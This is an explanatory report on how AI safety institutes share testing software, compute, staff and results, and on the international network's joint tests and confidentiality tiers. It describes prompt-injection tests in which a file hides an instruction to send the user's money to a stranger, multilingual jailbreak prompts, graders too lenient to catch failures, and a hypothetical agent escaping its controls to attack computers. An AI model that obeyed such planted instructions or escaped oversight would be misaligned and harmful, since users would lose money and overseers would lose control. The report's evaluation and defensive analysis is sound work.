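Free software should help users with mid-sized budgets most, because they have some capacity to use it but cannot afford to build everything themselves. Suppose writing software like Inspect takes 12 months of an engineer's time, or £120,000. Saving that amount makes little difference to a frontier developer. An institute with £200,000 a year can spend all of it on testing, instead of the £80,000 it would have had left after building the software. An institute with £10,000 can hire an engineer for only one month, so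 it gets very little done either way.

Free release can also spread mistakes. If everyone uses the same faulty test, everyone may be falsely reassured, and a laggard with nobody to read the logs is the least likely to notice. Abbas and colleagues warn about this and about a "monoculture" in which testers all miss the same dangers. Open code at least lets a skilled user find the fault and correct it for everyone else.

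### Sharing more than code

Governments could lend computing time to institutes that have too little. The British institute does much of its own research on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer at the University of Bristol, according to the website AI Tech Connect. It had previously relied on a small cluster and on access provided by AI companies, so the move made it less dependent on the companies it tests. Britain could let foreign testers use part of such a machine. Unlike code, computing time lent to Nairobi is no longer available to London. But the owner would lose little by lending 1% of a machine with 5,000 chips, and the 50 chips this provides all year might help the borrower a lot if it had people who could use them.

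Access to models is harder to share because companies control it. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute their new models before and after release, as Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government* reported. A small country has much less power to negotiate such access. Companies could cheaply offer its institute free use of their public models. This would be enough for ordinary tests, but not for testing the models without their safeguards.

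Institutes don't need permission to test open models. In July 2026, the British and American institutes tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to release its files that month, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Once the files are public, a Kenyan or Brazilian institute can run its own tests if it can get enough chips. But criminals can also use the files and try to remove the model's safeguards, so open release is a risky way to give testers access.

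Moving people is probably the best place to start. Allaire's sabbatical shows how much one visitor can leave behind, although it was not an exchange between governments. A poorer country would instead need to send its engineers to an experienced institute. At Arcadia's rate, six months would cost about £60,000 per engineer, and some would then take better-paid jobs at AI companies instead of going home.

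Arcadia's volunteer groups are a cheaper way to teach the same skills, because people can join from anywhere. Matt Fisher, an engineer in Melbourne who already had 20 years of software experience, began as a volunteer in July 2024 and was the project's main senior engineer by January 2025. But an institute starting with recent graduates would need to pay someone to work beside them for much longer than five weeks.

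## What AI safety institutes share only with partner governments

Anyone can download Inspect, but AI safety institutes do not publish everything they learn by using it. They share some results only with other governments, and some only with close allies.

The widest group of institutes formed in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, quoted a draft document that called the change a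 "re-focus". The new name probably fits what the members can do together better, because governments can agree on how to measure a model's abilities without agreeing on how dangerous it may be.

### What the joint tests found

The members have published three joint tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each institute did in them. Britain, Singapore and the United States led a pilot in November 2024.

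In February 2025, the institutes tested whether models that refuse a harmful request in English also refuse it in other languages. They translated almost 700 English prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and ways to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Singapore ran the prompts on two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Another model graded the answers, and speakers of each language checked the grades.

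*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards usually worked slightly less well in languages other than English, though results stayed within about 10% to 15% of the English ones. In several languages, including Telugu and Kiswahili, a model sometimes warned the user but still gave part of the harmful instructions.

The July 2025 test covered agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. In one kind of task, an agent had to read a file that contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed if it did its task and ignored the instruction. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model passed about 46% of the tests on fraud and leaks of private information, and the other about 23%.

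These low rates exaggerate the danger, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or by using a tool incorrectly. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. With 158 tasks and a single run in each language, a pass rate of 46% also has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so many of the smaller gaps between languages could be due to chance.

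The more useful finding is that two AI models used to mark the agents' behaviour disagreed with human markers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model and the language. They were usually too lenient, and they disagreed most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A developer that relies on automatic marking may therefore think its agent is safer than it is, especially in those languages.

Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office also ran hacking tests on two open models, changing one setting at a time to see how much the scores changed. The United States did not take part in the July exercise, but the others were able to use the American centre's version of Cybench because the centre had released it free online.

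The reports describe the methods in detail but do not reveal how each named model performed. The February report names the two models the institutes tested but does not show which got which score, and the July report does not name the models. The reports help other testers but not a hospital choosing between two models.

Adan and colleagues found no later joint test, and the network has instead worked on guidance. In February 2026, UK AISI reported in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that members wanted testers to explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them, but had not agreed on what information to withhold. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network completed its first best-practice document in time for a meeting in Seoul later that year and plans further guidance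 on agents.

### From public reports to intelligence channels

Some members share more with each other than with the whole network. Britain and Australia signed a memorandum in 2026 under which their institutes will exchange findings about AI capabilities, do joint research and swap staff, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*.

On 13 October 2026, Britain and Canada renewed a 2024 partnership. They promised regular exchanges on testing methods and better information-sharing, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting" (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The announcement does not define sensitive reporting, but it might include an unreleased model's ability to break into a common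 kind of computer system, or intelligence about a foreign group misusing AI.

| Who receives the information | What this level suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Methods, software and general findings | The joint test reports |
| Members of the network | Unfinished research and problems with tests | Technical workshops |
| One partner government | Early findings, joint research and staff exchanges | Britain and Australia |
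| Intelligence allies | Reports that could help an attacker or a rival | Britain and Canada |

Five Eyes already has secure computers, staff with security clearance and rules about who may pass on what, so using it is quicker than building a secure channel for AI. But six of the ten members of the AI safety institutes' network are outside Five Eyes, including France, Japan and South Korea. These countries could make bilateral agreements instead, though connecting every pair of members would take 45.

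### Why a result can be more sensitive than the test

Suppose an institute tests whether a model will help with a cyberattack if the user splits the request into harmless-looking steps. Other institutes can use that idea to test any model. If the institute finds that one model gives full instructions when the steps come in a certain order, that finding mainly helps the developer that has to fix the model and criminals who want to use it before the fix. The institute could reasonably publish the idea and restrict the finding.

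The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, applies similar reasoning to tests of whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Under its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, general methods and main findings are normally public, while detailed methods go only to trusted networks. Specific weaknesses are shared only with those who need to act on them, such as the developer and the relevant government agencies, until the developer has fixed them or a set time, perhaps 12 months, has passed.

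How much an institute should publish can depend on the result. If a model cannot help with a weapon, publishing the details gives criminals little, and some experts want extra openness so that others can check the claim. If the model can help, the testers may publish only an overall level of risk. Outsiders will then see more evidence for reassuring results than for alarming ones. An institute that usually publishes full results will also hint that a model is dangerous by publishing less about it. The institute could reduce both problems by deciding before each test what it will publish whatever the result, and restricting only the details that would help an attacker.

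Methods can be sensitive too. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a July 2026 post by Canada's institute, recommends openness by default but advises withholding test questions that contain dangerous knowledge. It also recommends withholding a large share of ordinary test questions so that they don't end up in training data.

Companies care most about the results institutes get before a model's release. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes judging information by whether it would help the network, whether it belongs to a company, and whether a leak would help someone build more capable AI or misuse it. She would share testing standards, tools such as Inspect and definitions of AI incidents with every member. She would decide case by case on detailed test methods, and on results shared after a model's release. She would keep pre-release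 results out of the network for now, though an institute might share them with one trusted ally.

Her main reason is that companies give institutes early access voluntarily and may stop if their secrets leak. A larger group makes a leak more likely. If each government had a 2% chance of leaking a result, independently of the others, the chance of a leak would be about 4% with two governments and 18% with ten.

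Canada's institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, disagree about how widely to share the most sensitive findings. The institute thinks testers could securely send ways of defeating a model's safeguards to the network's members. The Forum would disclose a specific weakness only to those who need to act on it, and withhold it even from trusted networks. Companies have a commercial reason to prefer the narrower rule, since a known weakness embarrasses them. The risk of leaks, which grows with each recipient, also supports that rule, at least for a model that only its developer can repair.

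### Members without much control, and countries outside

Kenya is the network's only African member. In the February 2025 test, its staff marked and analysed the Kiswahili answers. For the July test, they also wrote ten new fraud tasks, but Singapore ran those tasks and scored them with its own tools. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any joint test, so low income does not fully explain the division of work. Either country may have preferred its role.

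Adan and colleagues also examined twelve African projects on AI evaluation. African teams were highly independent in only two, where they controlled their own money or equipment as well as the test design. This link is partly true by definition, because the researchers count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Equipment alone was not enough, though. A study of fetal ultrasound used scans from five African countries and ran on a single consumer graphics card, but its African co-authors were credited only with collecting images. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test get direct access to the models and lead part of the work.

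India is not a member, although the July test included Telugu and Hindi. An Indian institute would have had good reason to investigate why automatic marking worked so badly in those languages.

China is not a member either, but it has its own counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai. China presents the organisation as a way to share AI technology and skills with developing countries. That will appeal to governments outside the network and Five Eyes, but a developing country that adopts Chinese models would also need the results of safety tests on them.

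In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, created a scientific panel of 40 independent experts to assess research on AI's opportunities and risks. The panel works mainly from existing research, so it will know little about results that governments share only through intelligence channels. If the leading institutes restrict more of their results, the panel will have less to tell the countries that depend on it.

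UN Secretary-General António Guterres has also called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries with skills, data and computing power. The African projects suggest that such a fund would do more for safety testing if it paid for permanent local teams that choose their own tests. Short grants of computing time would leave those teams dependent on whoever renews the grants.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

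In September 2026, after Presidents Trump and Xi met, the US and Chinese governments announced regular talks on AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government called them an "AI Dialogue". The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, as Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) also reports.

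On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He stressed that the two countries' interests would not always coincide. Trump and Xi were due to continue the dialogue in Shenzhen the following week.

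Rival governments can use an incident channel while disclosing fairly little to each other. For example, a government can warn that an AI agent has escaped its controls and is attacking foreign computers, without explaining how it built the agent. Exchanging testing practices carries more of the risks that Bucknall and colleagues described.

The channel could protect third countries if it helps Washington and Beijing contain an accident quickly. But neither government has to pass a warning on to other countries, such as Kenya or Brazil. A duty to warn every country at risk, like the one governments adopted after Chernobyl, would be harder to define for AI incidents, because a rogue agent can reach any country with an internet connection.

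In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), Chatham House suggested that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically possible only in a crisis. Governments agreed the Chernobyl convention quickly, which fits that view.

### An international project and a list of common interests

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) proposes an international AI safety project that would give leading researchers more computing power and better access to advanced models than most could get alone. The project would publish its safety findings and license its other innovations to members, so countries would have a reason to pay and everyone could still use the safety research. The nuclear research clubs also reward their members, but by making outsiders wait for the safety results.

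The main objection is that companies would not trust an international staff with their most advanced models, since researchers might copy a model or learn how to build a similar one. Ho and co-authors reply that the project could vet its researchers and let them study models through controlled systems without receiving the files. This access would be enough for many tests, but research on a model's internal workings needs deeper access, so the project might have to do it at the company's offices or on an open model.

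The project would also have to decide which findings count as safety. Members could call a method that improves both safety and capabilities, such as training on human feedback, an innovation and keep it to themselves. The project could limit these disputes by deciding how to label each line of research before it begins, much as American agencies must decide whether research will be secret before they award a grant.

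The Singapore Consensus calls for much less. Researchers from several countries, including the United States and China, wrote the first version in 2025, and another followed in 2026. The document sets out research priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. It also identifies areas where even competitors gain by working together, such as developing ways to verify claims about AI systems and standards for managing risk. Rival aircraft makers similarly share safety information.

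A sceptic could object that this list commits nobody to spend money or disclose anything. Competitors may also agree on these subjects because little depends on them. But modest joint work can help researchers learn whom they can trust, and they may share more later. American and Soviet weapons scientists shared more after jointly measuring nuclear tests, though Russia's urgent need for help may explain much of this.

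### Candour, repeated work and delayed warnings

Restricted sharing probably makes institutes and companies more candid. A company is more likely to let an institute test an unfinished model if its competitors will not see the scores, and testers can admit that a test is faulty before anyone outside relies on it. Outsiders cannot measure this benefit, because any case where a private warning prevented harm would also be secret. The strongest evidence, though indirect, is that companies have voluntarily let the British and American institutes test models before release.

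The repeated work caused by withholding findings is easier to see. If one institute discovers that a popular test is unreliable and tells nobody, the others may each have to check it themselves, as the British and American testers did with Inspect's free tests. A second check may catch the first team's mistake, but a ninth adds very little. Publishing faults in tests is rarely dangerous, so there is seldom a good reason to restrict these findings.

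Whether secrecy leaves outsiders unprotected depends on how they use the model. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, the institute can report a weakness privately and the developer can repair it for every customer at once. A clinic in Nairobi is then safer without learning about the problem. If the clinic has downloaded an open model, nobody can repair that copy remotely. The clinic needs a warning that names the model and version, even if it omits the method of attack. Under the Frontier Model Forum's rules, a warning that names the model might have to wait for a repair or for the time limit, and the clinic would keep using the model until then.
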